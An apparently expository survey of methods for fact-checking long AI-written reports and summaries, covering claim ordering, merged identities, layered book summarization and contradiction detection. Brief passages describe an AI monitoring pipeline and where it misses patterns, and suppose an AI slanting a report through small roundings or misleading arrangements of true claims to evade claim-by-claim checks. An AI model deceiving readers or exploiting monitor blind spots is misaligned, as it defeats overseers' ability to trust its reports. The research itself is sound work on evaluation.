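SciFact labels the claim "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" as true, based on a study that found no convincing link between common variants of the CHEK2 gene and breast cancer. The same study estimated that the odds of cancer were more than twice as high with a rare variant, though with a wide margin of error. Much of the claim's wording matches the study, but the claim extends a finding about common variants to the whole gene.

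An AI-written report on language learning made a similar mistake. It claimed that positive emotions correlated with higher engagement (0.798) and that negative emotions reduced participation. The number was correct, but the study had combined positive and negative emotions into one measure. A checker that looked for the number could accept the sentence.

One remedy is to make the model explicitly compare the claim's wording with the source's. CLAIMGATE compared asking for a verdict directly with having the model first restate the claim, quote the relevant source text, and match the two. Overall accuracy was the same, but serious errors fell from 13 to 5 with the second method. In most of the 13, the model had called a true claim containing a word like "can't" or "only" false. The second method also produced fewer definite verdicts.

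### When no single page contains the claim

Pavlíček and colleagues use the invented claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. One page shows that Mira founded Acme, another that Mira was born in Alder, and a third that Alder is a city in France. It takes all three pages to prove the claim.

If Alder were in Belgium, the claim would be false, but no single page would contradict it. This would be an interaction error in the evidence, because it shows only when the pages are read together. Splitting the report into atomic claims doesn't solve the problem, since the claim is already short. A checker that compares the claim with one page at a time would miss the error because it splits up the evidence.

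Several systems check a claim against one source at a time. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores a claim with several citations against each source separately. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) accepts a claim only if at least one document supports it. Both designs work when several sources make the same claim, but they can reject a claim that combines information from several sources. In two of Pavlíček and colleagues' cases, the model correctly accepted a claim that two passages supported only when taken together. A later rule overturned both verdicts because neither passage was enough by itself.

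The search is harder too. The page about Alder shares no important word with the Acme claim except the country, so a search for the claim could easily miss it. If a system finds each of the three necessary pages 85% of the time, and the searches are independent, it finds all three only 61% of the time.

Pavlíček and colleagues had the system answer the questions in order, first finding the founder's name and then searching for her birthplace. This lowered accuracy by 14 to 23 points, even with the small collections. Many of the failures came from plans or intermediate answers in an invalid format, so a stronger model might do better.

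Letting the model combine sources creates the opposite risk, since it may fill a gap with a guess. The checking prompt in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, lets the model combine evidence from several sources but not infer missing premises. Under that rule, the model could accept the Acme claim if it had all three pages, but not if it had to assume that Alder was in France.

### Retrieved passages or the complete source

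When the evidence is spread over one long source, the checker can read the whole source instead of searching it. Two studies tested both methods on novels.

*FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) had models check 723 claims from AI-written summaries of seven books. Readers of the books had found 69 of these claims to be false. GPT-4 Turbo's F1 on the false claims was 0.25 with five retrieved passages of up to 256 tokens each, and 0.39 with the entire book. Claude 3 Opus reached 0.58 with the entire book. Better retrieval of short passages might not have helped much, since GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.26 even with quotations that the human readers had chosen as evidence. About half of the false claims in the full study required indirect reasoning to refute.

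Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, gave GPT-4o a true and a false version of a claim about a novel, in separate calls. It got credit only if it judged both correctly, which would happen 25% of the time by guessing. These are the results on about 350 pairs:

| Evidence given to GPT-4o | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| 5 excerpts | 28.9% |
| 25 excerpts | 46.5% |
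| 50 excerpts | 51.0% |
| Entire book | 58.2% |

The excerpts averaged 285 words, so 50 of them made up a substantial part of a book. In a separate check of 121 pairs, annotators decided that 48% required reasoning over the whole book, while 12% could be settled from one or two sentences.

These results favour the complete source, but the conditions made retrieval difficult. Novels leave much implicit, and both studies searched by matching words, which can miss a passage that expresses the same idea in different words. A date in a government notice is much easier to find. Both studies also used models from 2024, and newer models may differ in how well they read an entire book.

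Reading the complete source also costs far more. Checking 20 claims against a 120,000-token book, with one call per claim, takes 2.4 million input tokens, compared with about 26,000 in total if each call gets five short passages instead. Prompt caching would narrow the cost gap. But a research report may cite dozens of sources, and a checker that reads only one of them in full would still miss an error that shows up only when two are read together.

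## True claims that add up to a false account

Suppose a report on the invented company Nordpump contains this account:

> Nordpump installed new control software in its largest heat pump. Customers complained that the pump was shutting down in cold weather. The company recalled 3,000 units.

The complaints came in January, the recall in February, and the new software, issued as the repair, in March. All three sentences are true, but their order would lead most readers to conclude wrongly that the software caused the shutdowns.

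A system that extracts atomic claims and judges each one turns these three sentences into three claims. The company's records support all of them, so the account gets a FActScore of 100%. A better search for sources wouldn't help, because no claim is false. The sentences also don't contradict each other.

In chunked review, this would usually be a local error, because the three sentences would nearly always be in the same piece, where a reviewer with the company's records could compare the dates. Splitting the account into atomic claims makes it an interaction error.

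### Shuffling true events into a false story

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a benchmark of such texts called MontageLie, after the film technique of creating new meaning by rearranging scenes. In their illustration, Mike was violent first and Amy broke up with him afterwards, but the false version suggests that her outing with John set off Mike's violence.

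The benchmark starts from 1,303 summaries of literary texts and TV episodes. The summaries average about 260 words and the originals about 4,200. GPT-4o-mini broke each summary into a chronological list of events, and the researchers shuffled the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new summary by adding one event at a time. In each prompt, the researchers told the model that the new event had happened after the earlier ones, because it often failed to keep the shuffled order when it got the whole list at once.

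Zheng and colleagues measured the disorder by counting inversions, which are pairs of events in the wrong order. A list of $n$ events has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so

$$\text{ShuffleD}=\frac{\text{inversions}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The Nordpump account puts the software before both the complaints and the recall. This inverts two of the three pairs of events, so its ShuffleD is 0.67. The benchmark has four levels of difficulty, from "easy" (ShuffleD of 0.80 to 0.90) to "extreme" (0.05 to 0.15), because a false story is harder to recognize when fewer pairs are inverted.

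Annotators checked 200 of the shuffled summaries. At every level, at least 96% differed in meaning from the original, and at least 98% kept the events intact.

The table shows how often each method gave a true summary a higher score than a false one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, with GPT-4o-mini | 50.9% | 51.1% | 50.2% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
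| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.5% | 56.9% | 56.8% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, whole text | 65.8% | 65.8% | 63.1% | 59.2% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 68.8% | 66.4% | 63.2% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| DoveScore, with GPT-4o-mini | 69.1% | 68.3% | 65.8% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

FActScore did no better than guessing. AlignScore did slightly better, but it probably wasn't detecting the order, since it scored about the same on lightly shuffled stories as on nearly reversed ones. ROUGE-1, which counts shared words regardless of order, reached 54%. Small differences in wording may have made some of the false summaries detectable, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them but not the original true ones.

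The two whole-text judges did better on heavily shuffled stories, which suggests that they were somewhat sensitive to order even though their prompt didn't ask them to check it. Their instructions were to look for factual errors, rate from 1 to 5 whether the source supported the statements, and reply with only the number. Alharbi's reviewers caught more planted errors when the prompt specified which passages to compare, so asking the judges about chronology might have helped too. The judges were also small or inexpensive models, so we can infer little from the results about how a strong 2026 model would do.

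### Checking the order as well as the claims

Zheng and colleagues propose a fix called DoveScore, shown in the last row of the table. A model first separates events, such as the recall, from descriptions that aren't tied to a time, such as the pump's weight. It then checks each claim against the source. Finally, it puts the supported events in chronological order twice, once according to the source and once according to the text under review.

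Let $S_E$ and $S_D$ be the shares of events and descriptions that the source supports, and $\alpha$ the share of all claims that are events. The order score $S_O$ is 1 minus the ShuffleD between the two lists. Then

$$\text{DoveScore}=\alpha\,S_E\,S_O+(1-\alpha)\,S_D$$

The Nordpump account contains three supported events and no descriptions. Its order score is 1/3, so its DoveScore is 0.33, compared with a FActScore of 1.

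The sorting has to follow the time of the events instead of the order of the sentences, because writers often tell things out of order. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on 360 narrative passages annotated for how events relate in time. Among pairs in which one event came before the other, the later event appeared first in the text 23.9% of the time. Only a quarter of the passages were in order throughout. A checker that compared sentence positions would raise many false alarms. But an account without dates, like the one about Nordpump, doesn't specify which event came first, so the model has to infer what order a reader would assume.

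With the same underlying model, DoveScore was about 15 points better than FActScore. It was only one point better than GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text, and slightly worse at the extreme level. So adding the order back did little more than make up for splitting the text. The false summary still scored at least as well as the true one in roughly a third of comparisons. Zheng and colleagues say the sorting step most needs work.

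A single score can also hide a serious reversal in a longer text. Suppose the Nordpump account had ten events and only the software was out of place, coming before the complaints and the recall. Two of the 45 pairs would be inverted, and the order score would be 0.96. The account would be less shuffled than anything in the benchmark's hardest level, but readers would still blame the software. A list of the inverted pairs would be more useful than the score to someone correcting a report, and DoveScore's two sorted lists already contain the information needed to make one.

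### True facts about different people

Splitting a text into separate claims loses their order, and it can also hide that they describe different people. The main example in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) is a biography of Dick Hanley by Llama 2 13B, which gives his birth year as 1936 and his death as 1970. A swimmer called Dick Hanley was born in 1936, and a different Dick Hanley, known for American football, died in 1970. Wikipedia supports every claim in the biography, but the person it describes never existed.

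Decontextualization doesn't solve this problem. It replaces "he" with "Dick Hanley", which looks complete but still doesn't show which man the claim is about.

Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by an average of 4.6 people on Wikipedia. They gave models five Wikipedia passages for each name and asked for a biography. The passage titles sometimes included labels such as "(Swimmer)", so a careful writer could often have told the people apart.

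Their fix, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks every claim in the group against that page alone. The Hanley biography forms one group, so either the birth claim or the death claim fails. If a text openly described two men, its claims would form two groups and its score would not drop.

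Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models, and Chiang and Lee compared the results with automatic scores. Under plain FActScore, they counted a claim as supported if any Wikipedia page supported it.

| Model | FActScore, human | D-FActScore, human | FActScore, automatic | D-FActScore, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 98.7% | 96.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 95.3% | 86.4% |
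| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 95.8% | 88.5% |

In the human scores, Llama beat Tulu by 2.9 points on FActScore but trailed it by 4.8 on D-FActScore. Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which kept the individual claims accurate, but it rarely distinguished between the people they described. Its biographies combined facts about 1.7 people on average, yet nearly always read as if they were about one person.

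The automatic version caught only part of the problem. For Llama, the gap between the two scores was 16 points when people did the scoring and 9 when models did. Models and human scorers largely agreed on how many people each text seemed to describe, so the shortfall probably comes from the later steps, in which a model picks the page and judges the claims.

Checking claims about a person against a single page can also mean rejecting true ones. A claim about an actor may appear only on the page of a film, as in the Lanny Flaherty biography. Outside Wikipedia, there may be no single page to use. Chiang and Lee give the example of a doctoral student, for whom a checker would first have to work out which LinkedIn profile and list of publications belong to the same person.

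### What the separate claims no longer show

The errors in these texts differ in what the split takes away, and one of them would remain even if the text stayed whole.

| Kind of error | Information the split removes | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Which event seems to come first | Compare the order of events in the text and in the source |
| Identity | Which claims seem to be about the same person or thing | Group those claims and judge them against one person's records |
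| Implied cause | Which event seems to explain another | Write the cause out as a claim and judge it |
| Omission | None, since the missing fact was never in the text | List the source's main facts and look for each one in the text |

A text can put events in the right order and still give a false cause. Chiang and Lee's example is a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because no mountain in Japan is higher than Mount Fuji. Both halves are true, but neither is an event, so DoveScore would have nothing to sort. D-FActScore wouldn't catch the error either, and Chiang and Lee leave false causes to future work.

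Later work has tried to recover causes that the text states. In *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from ordinary answers by GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. About 13% of the claims were incomplete, and half of those had lost a condition. One answer said that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewelry disappeared, but the extracted claim left out the "if". On average, SAFE extracted about 25 claims from each answer and missed 1.24 relations of time or cause.

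VeriFact looks for words in the original text that don't appear in any extracted claim. Three models then judge whether those words express a missing relation. If any of them finds one, a model writes it as an additional claim, which the system checks with a web search like the other claims. This refinement cut the number of missing relations by 37%, but that figure doesn't measure how many false relations the system catches.

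VeriFact would probably miss the error in the Nordpump account. The account implies the false cause without stating it, so the extracted claims can include every word of the text and still leave that cause out. To catch the error, a checker would have to write out what a reader is likely to conclude ("The new software caused the shutdowns") and then judge that conclusion. D-FActScore accounts for the reader's impression when it groups claims about a person, but neither DoveScore nor VeriFact writes out an implied cause for checking.

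Checking every pair of claims for a falsely implied cause would be simple, but an answer with 25 claims has 300 pairs. If the checker wrongly flagged 2% of them, it would raise six false alarms per answer. Checking only events that the text places close together would be more practical, but it would miss causes implied across many pages.

To catch omissions, a reviewer has to start from the source and check whether the report covers it. Suppose the Nordpump report includes a trial in which the pump cut heating bills by 40% in 12 houses, but omits a second trial in which it cut them by 5% in 200 houses. The reviewer couldn't discover the second trial by comparing the report's claims with one another, or even by reading the whole report.

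*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can detect omissions in summaries of conversations by asking them whether the summary mentioned each turn. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 83% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 60%. This test only shows whether something is missing, so the reviewer still has to decide which omissions would change a reader's conclusion. Human annotators found at least one missing detail in 73% of the summaries, but most such gaps are harmless because a summary is supposed to leave things out. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages, found that models given only a message and some context were often unreliable at identifying how the message misled, particularly when the answer depended on omitted information.

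### How often this happens in ordinary text

Zheng and colleagues shuffled their stories on purpose, and Chiang and Lee chose names because several people shared them, so such texts may be rare outside benchmarks.

No one appears to have measured how often an ordinary model output misleads even though every claim in it is true. The closest evidence shows that errors of order and identity are common, but it doesn't exclude texts that also contain false claims.

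Ramnath and colleagues had annotators check 192 summaries that Llama 3.3 70B had written of conversations between people and an AI assistant. No errors had been planted, but 24% of the summaries put turns in the wrong order or attributed something to the wrong speaker. One frequent mistake occurred when a person asked for a suggestion, the assistant asked what they needed, and the person answered. The summary moved the answer into the first request. Each remark was really made, but the new order unfairly made the assistant seem to ask about something the person had already explained.

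Readers complained about order even more often in summaries of novels. Kim and colleagues found that people who had read the books criticized the chronology of 33% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and 62% of Mixtral's, though these models date from 2023 and early 2024. Few summaries were made up entirely of true claims. In all but five of roughly 130, there was at least one claim that a reader faulted or couldn't verify. Kim and colleagues don't report whether any of those five were misleading as a whole.

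The problem still matters for AI review. If a reviewer checks a summary claim by claim and someone corrects every false claim it finds, the corrected summary may contain only true claims and still get the chronology wrong. Review can therefore produce the kind of text that the benchmarks contain.

How often ordinary outputs arrange true claims misleadingly also matters less if the writer wants to mislead. Zheng and colleagues consider rearranged truths a realistic tool for misinformation campaigns. A writer that expects a claim-by-claim check has a reason to use them, because the check might catch a false claim but would miss a misleading order.

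Current models can detect some of these errors when prompted to look for them directly. Ramnath and colleagues gave model judges the conversation, a definition of one kind of error and a few examples. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 78% at detecting wrong order, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 73%. Both did much worse at detecting when the summary had changed the meaning of a word or phrase, at 55% and 52%, although such errors are usually visible in a single sentence. But the conversations had at most 20 turns and the longest summary had nine sentences, so a judge could easily compare everything at once.

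## Summarizing books in layers so that they can be judged

Rating a summary of a novel fairly takes much longer than rating a summary of a short conversation, because the rater has to read the novel first. One solution is to split both the summarizing and the judging into small steps, so that each person checks only one.

### Judging one step of an argument

An early test of this idea used only people. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), by the research nonprofit Ought, examines whether people who each see a fragment of an argument can together tell if its conclusion is true.

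The arguments were about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with a few subclaims, each backed by short quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

Each judge saw one step at a time. Some estimated how likely a subclaim was to be true, given the quotations. Others estimated how likely the main claim was to be true, assuming all the subclaims were. At least four people judged every step, and the system accepted a claim only if all its steps passed.

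Judges who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the system accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the data, and the result depended heavily on it. With a different pass mark, the system accepted 12 of the true claims and 9 of the false ones. Simpler arguments without subclaims did about as well, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra layer helped.

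Some false claims passed because the evidence against them was scattered across the review. One was that a film featured high-school activists, supported by quotations in which Ebert called them "kids" and "brats". Several other remarks in the review, including one that a member of the group had finished college, suggest that he meant immature adults. The second expert couldn't fit those remarks into the 200 characters allowed for a rebuttal.

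### A tree of summaries

A year later, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI used a similar division of work to train GPT-3. They wanted it to learn from people's judgments of its book summaries, but a labeler needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it. GPT-3 couldn't read a whole book either, because its context window held only 2,048 tokens.

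A program first cut each book into about 200 sections of about 600 tokens, or roughly a page, each. The model summarized each section in at most 128 tokens. It then summarized groups of 10 to 13 of these summaries, and repeated the process on the results until one summary covered the whole book. This usually took four rounds, and most rounds made the text five to ten times shorter. The model also received earlier summaries from the same level for context on the preceding events.

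Wu and colleagues trained the model on single nodes of this tree, each of which is one summarizing task, such as turning twelve summaries into one. Labelers wrote summaries for the model to imitate at some nodes and picked the better of two model summaries at others. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model on these choices, much as CriticGPT was trained on ratings. They treated each node separately, so the model got no reward or penalty for how a summary at the bottom of the tree affected the final text.

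Labelers compared each summary only with the text the model had summarized. In the lowest layer, this text was a page of the book. In higher layers, it was a set of summaries, so labelers could judge a summary of several chapters without reading any of them. A single task took less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarize a book.

However, labelers had to treat the lower summaries as correct. If one of them named the wrong murderer, the summary above it would look accurate if it repeated the mistake. Wu and colleagues considered letting labelers consult the book when the summaries were confusing or contradictory, but left this for later because it would have complicated the task and the software, and because their models had little room for extra text.

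### Ratings from people who had read the book

Wu and colleagues did need people to read entire books to evaluate the final summaries. They chose 40 popular books published in 2020, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book and each wrote a summary, then rated the model-written summaries and each other's from 1 to 7.

Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes got the same scores, so Wu and colleagues say the model matched human quality for about 5% of books. On average, its summaries were still much worse than the human ones.

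The ratings for whole books were also significantly lower than those for the individual tasks at any level. Judging each step separately can make the final result look better than it is, because every level can add errors and labelers who see only one step don't see the errors from the levels below.

The researchers compared three ways of training:

- **Imitation** used only the summaries that labelers had written, from all parts of the tree.
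- **Reinforcement learning on the first subtree** used the first 10 to 13 sections of a book and the summary that joins them.
- **Reinforcement learning on the full tree** used tasks from every level.

With the largest model, both kinds of reinforcement learning clearly beat imitation. Training on the first subtree worked about as well as training on the full tree. So the model could apply what it learned from the first few pages of books to the remaining pages and the higher levels, where it had received no feedback.

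Feedback on the higher levels was less useful than expected. The last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues couldn't explain why. One possible reason is that labelers agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, which would make their feedback noisier at the higher levels.

The book summaries often read like lists of events. More training on the final summary might have fixed this, but the researchers found training at that level difficult. Labelers complained most often that the model confused characters. In the novel *In an Instant*, a girl called Finn dies in a crash and watches over the survivors as a ghost. In one model summary, her friend Mo dies instead and then attends a wedding. Other summaries missed the main point, including one of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* that never mentioned his presidency.

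All six nonfiction books in the test were among the 11 books with the highest average ratings. Reports may therefore be easier to summarize in layers than novels, though six books are weak evidence.

### How a clue disappears on the way up

The model sometimes made mistakes in the lowest layer of summaries because it lacked context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal.

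An accurate summary can also hide an error. Suppose page 12 of the heat pump report says that the company tested a pump only in mild weather, and page 38 recommends the pump for northern Norway. This is an interaction error. The weather looks like a minor detail on page 12, so the summary of that page may say only that the pump cut heating bills by 40% in tests. The summaries would then contain no reason to doubt the recommendation on page 38, and a labeler who checked each summary against its input might approve them all.

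Suppose a detail has an 80% chance of surviving each of three levels. It then reaches the top 51% of the time:

$$0.8^3\approx 0.51$$

A reader of the top summary can notice the conflict only if both details are there. If they survive independently of each other, the chance is

$$0.51^2\approx 0.26$$

With the four rounds that were usual for the books in the OpenAI study, the two figures drop to 41% and 17%.

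The model that writes the last summary is more likely than the reader to get both details, because each has to survive only two levels of summarizing to reach it. Both do so 41% of the time. If the details come from neighbouring sections that the system joins at the second level, each has to survive only one summary, and both reach the model that joins them 64% of the time. Even when both details reach a model, it may keep only one and not mention the conflict.

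The 80% is an assumption, and probably too high for a detail that looks minor, since each round removes most of the text. *KV-LTM* (2026), a paper on memory for AI assistants, cites a test in which three successive rounds of compression lost 54% of a project's constraints. If each round lost the same share, each kept about 77%, and constraints are information that a summary should try to keep. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) says that summaries tend to lose exact numbers and exceptions first, and contradictions often depend on both.

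Repeated rewriting can do more harm than the short length of a summary. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), agents worked one after another, each leaving the next a 300-character note. An agent that received the complete record did about as well as one that had done the earlier work itself. In the ten test worlds where handing over did the most damage, writing notes from earlier notes instead of the full record accounted for 70% of the loss with GPT-6.1 Sol, 82% with GPT-6 Astra, and 40% with a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Terra. These shares may differ in other worlds, where the losses were smaller.

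A standard result from information theory, which *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) applies to AI memory, explains why later steps can't recover a dropped detail. If $X$ is the original text, $Z$ its summary and $A$ the answer to a later question, then

$$I(A;Z)\le I(A;X)$$

where $I$ measures how much the text reveals about the answer. The summary can never reveal more than the original, and the model has to write it before anyone knows the question.

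Knowing the question in advance does help. Wu and colleagues tested whether their book summaries contained the answers to 100 questions about the books. Ordinary summaries contained correct answers to 10. When the model also saw the question at every step of the tree, the final texts contained correct answers to 29. The researchers graded the answers themselves, and the system had to process the whole book again for each question. A reviewer could similarly tell the model to keep all test conditions and figures, but this would help only with the kinds of error someone had anticipated.

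### Merging summaries or updating one text

A model can also read a book in order and update one summary as it goes, instead of building a tree. The running summary in OpenAIReview works in much the same way. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on 100 recently published books, which averaged 190,000 tokens.

The researchers hired four annotators to read summaries by GPT-4 and mark anything confusing, such as a character who appears without introduction. The annotators marked 353 problems in the merged summaries and 840 in the updated ones. To test more models, the researchers then had GPT-4 look for the same kinds of problems. The table shows the percentage of sentences in which GPT-4 found no problems.

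| Model | Section length in tokens | Merging | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 89.1% | 82.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 84.2% | 67.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2,048 | 81.5% | 64.5% |
| Claude 2 | 2,048 | 91.1% | 78.6% |
| Claude 2 | 88,000 | 90.3% | 90.9% |

Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each summary one sentence at a time, with the whole summary as context, as in Focus Sentence Prompting. When they asked for all the problems at once, it produced too many trivial questions.

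Updating did worse with short sections, probably because it is a harder task. At each step, the model has to decide what to add, what to drop and whether to reorganize the text. An average book has about 93 sections of 2,048 tokens, so a detail from the first section has to survive 92 updates. Even if each update kept it 99% of the time, it would be in the final summary only 40% of the time. With sections of 88,000 tokens, the same book needs only three, and Claude 2's score rose by 12 points.

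*ConCise* (2026) proposes a way to avoid this repeated loss in systems that answer questions through several rounds of search. After each round, the system adds a conclusion to a list and never rewrites it. The first extraction can still miss something, but later rounds can't damage what is already on the list. The drawback is that the list keeps growing.

The annotators' preferences depended on more than coherence. When they compared pairs of summaries written by GPT-4, they preferred the updated summary's level of detail in 83% of cases and the merged summary's in 11%. Overall, they chose the merged summary slightly more often, 54% to 44%.

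These results are weak evidence of how accurate or complete the summaries were, because the annotators didn't read the books. A summary can omit half the plot and still be easy to follow. With the longer sections, Claude 2 left out the whole story of the first generation in *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of one family. All the models are several years old, but both methods are still in use, including in *BookAsSumQA* (2025), a test of book summaries.

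### Giving the merging step some of the original text

A model that merges summaries might make fewer mistakes if it could also see passages from the source. Ou and Lapata (2025) tested this in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, using 151 sets of court documents and 194 books, all longer than 100,000 tokens.

In their most successful version, a small model picks important sentences from each section while Llama 3.1 summarizes the section. The merging step then receives the summaries and the sentences. They also tried merging the sentences alone. The scores below, for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, measure how well the facts in the final summary match those in an expert's summary.

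| Input to the merging step | Court documents | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 48.2 | 42.2 |
| Summaries and source sentences | 49.7 | 45.6 |
| Source sentences | 42.7 | 23.5 |
| No merging, text in one call | 41.5 | 35.2 |

Adding source sentences to the summaries helped a little, but using source sentences alone did much worse than using summaries alone. A few original sentences may describe one scene in detail, while a summary of the same length can cover several events. The comparison in the last row is slightly unfair because the researchers cut off texts that exceeded the model's context window.

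For one book, they also checked every claim in the final summaries. With summaries and source sentences, 72.7% of the claims were correct, compared with 59.1% with summaries alone. These percentages fit 16 and 13 correct claims out of 22, so the difference may be only three claims. Two automatic measures that compared all the book summaries with the source showed almost no improvement, with one rising by 0.7 points and the other falling by 1.5.

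Giving the merging step source text is better suited to correcting a distorted detail than to recovering a lost one. If the merging step received the original sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* alongside a summary that mentioned a ball, it could infer that the man wanted a dance. But the system selects sentences before it has the later passages that show which ones matter, and at each higher level it chooses only from the sentences it kept at the level below. If it drops the sentence about mild weather on page 12, it can't recover that sentence when it reaches the recommendation from page 38.

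A system could instead search the full source again at each merge, using the new summary to decide what to look for. For example, the recommendation for northern Norway might lead it to search for test conditions and find page 12. Ou and Lapata didn't test this.

### Patterns that appear only after summarizing

Summaries can also reveal problems that are invisible in any single piece. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a 2025 post by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic uses summaries to look for misuse of a feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site, but hundreds of such requests from the same user may be the work of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

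A filter that judges one interaction at a time can't easily tell these apart, and a model can't read hundreds of long interactions at once. Anthropic's system therefore summarizes each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. Each summary has a fixed structure that includes what the user wanted and what happened as a result. A second step usually collects the summaries for one user and describes the overall pattern, any possible harm and how serious it is. It also cites typical interactions so a human reviewer can check the originals.

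This works because the evidence of a click farm is repeated across many requests. If a user made 300 such requests and the summaries recorded the click only half the time, about 150 mentions would remain. The mild weather appears only once in the heat pump report, so a single omission is enough to hide the error.

Harm that depends on several details is harder to catch. Suppose a user orders three chemicals in three separate interactions, and only the combination is dangerous. If each summary has an 80% chance of including the chemical's name, all three names reach the second step only about half the time.

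An AI writing a long report could create a similar pattern by rounding every figure slightly in one company's favour. A reviewer who saw only one page would probably ignore the rounding. Summarizing each page could reveal the bias, but only if the summaries recorded the direction of each rounding, which an ordinary summary would leave out.

Sumers and colleagues had members of Anthropic's safety team compare summaries of single interactions with the originals. The team judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether an interaction was harmful. These figures include summaries with minor faults. The system also flagged attempts to buy materials for explosives, although its instructions did not specifically mention them.

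The post gives no figures for the second step, which has to find the patterns. It says the overall summaries were highly reliable and that the team measured precision and recall against human judgment. But reviewers read the overall summary first and opened the original interactions only if it indicated a possible violation. This can expose false alarms, but reviewers had no reason to look for a harmful pattern that the summary left out.

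## Finding contradictions between distant passages

The mild-weather tests on page 12 of the heat pump report and the recommendation for northern Norway on page 38 are easy to compare side by side. A system can make such comparisons across a whole text by extracting the claims and having a model judge every pair. This avoids losing details over several rounds of summarizing, but the number of pairs soon becomes unmanageable.

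### The number of combinations

A text with $n$ claims has

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\ \text{pairs}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6}\ \text{triples}$$

With 100 claims, that makes 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. With 1,000 claims, it makes 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

Suppose a model wrongly reports a conflict in 0.1% of pairs. Over 499,500 pairs, it raises about 500 false alarms. If the text contains ten real contradictions and the model finds them all, only 2% of its reports are correct, and checking them at one minute each takes a person more than eight hours.

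Comparing larger pieces takes fewer calls. Twenty two-page pieces form 190 pairs, so 190 calls of four pages each would bring every two passages in the report together at least once. The model would read each page 19 times, or about 513,000 tokens in total. It would still have to detect any contradiction within the four pages in each call, and Alharbi's reviewers seldom compared passages unless prompted to.

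Another way to save money is to start with a cheap filter. *LegalWiz* (2025) describes a system for legal documents in which a fast search picks out candidate pairs. A small entailment model, which judges whether one statement supports or contradicts another, then labels them. A larger model checks only the pairs that the small model labels as contradictions or can't label confidently, and people check what remains. If the search misses a pair, the later steps can't recover it.

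### Plot holes in stories

Many plot holes are contradictions between distant passages. For example, Dr Watson has a war wound in his arm in one Sherlock Holmes story and in his leg in the next. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) inserted such contradictions into short stories and tested whether models could find them.

A model divided each story into three acts and listed facts from the first act. A model then rewrote the whole story as if one of those facts were false, and the researchers joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. For example, a miller who is deaf in the first act might later overhear a plan. The researchers used only facts of moderate importance, since changing a trivial one may affect nothing later and changing a central one can make the story absurd. At least three people checked each altered story, and about 70% passed.

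The main test contains 207 altered and 207 unaltered stories, averaging about 730 words. A second test contains 97 altered and 103 unaltered fairy tales, averaging about 2,700 words. The reviewer has to decide whether a story contains an error and, if so, identify the sentences with the error and the sentences they contradict.

The last column of the table follows from the published precision and recall.

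| Method | Stories | Altered stories flagged | Error located | Unaltered stories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Short | 83% | 64% | 31% |
| | Long | 77% | 33% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with verifier | Short | 63% | 51% | 15% |
| | Long | 49% | 30% | 31% |
| o1, medium effort | Short | 42% | 32% | 2% |
| | Long | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Every pair of sentences | Short | 100% | 2% | 94% |
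| | Long | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Claude flagged almost as many of the longer altered stories as the shorter ones but located only half as many errors in them. It often flagged a story for the wrong reason, and it also flagged most of the unaltered stories.

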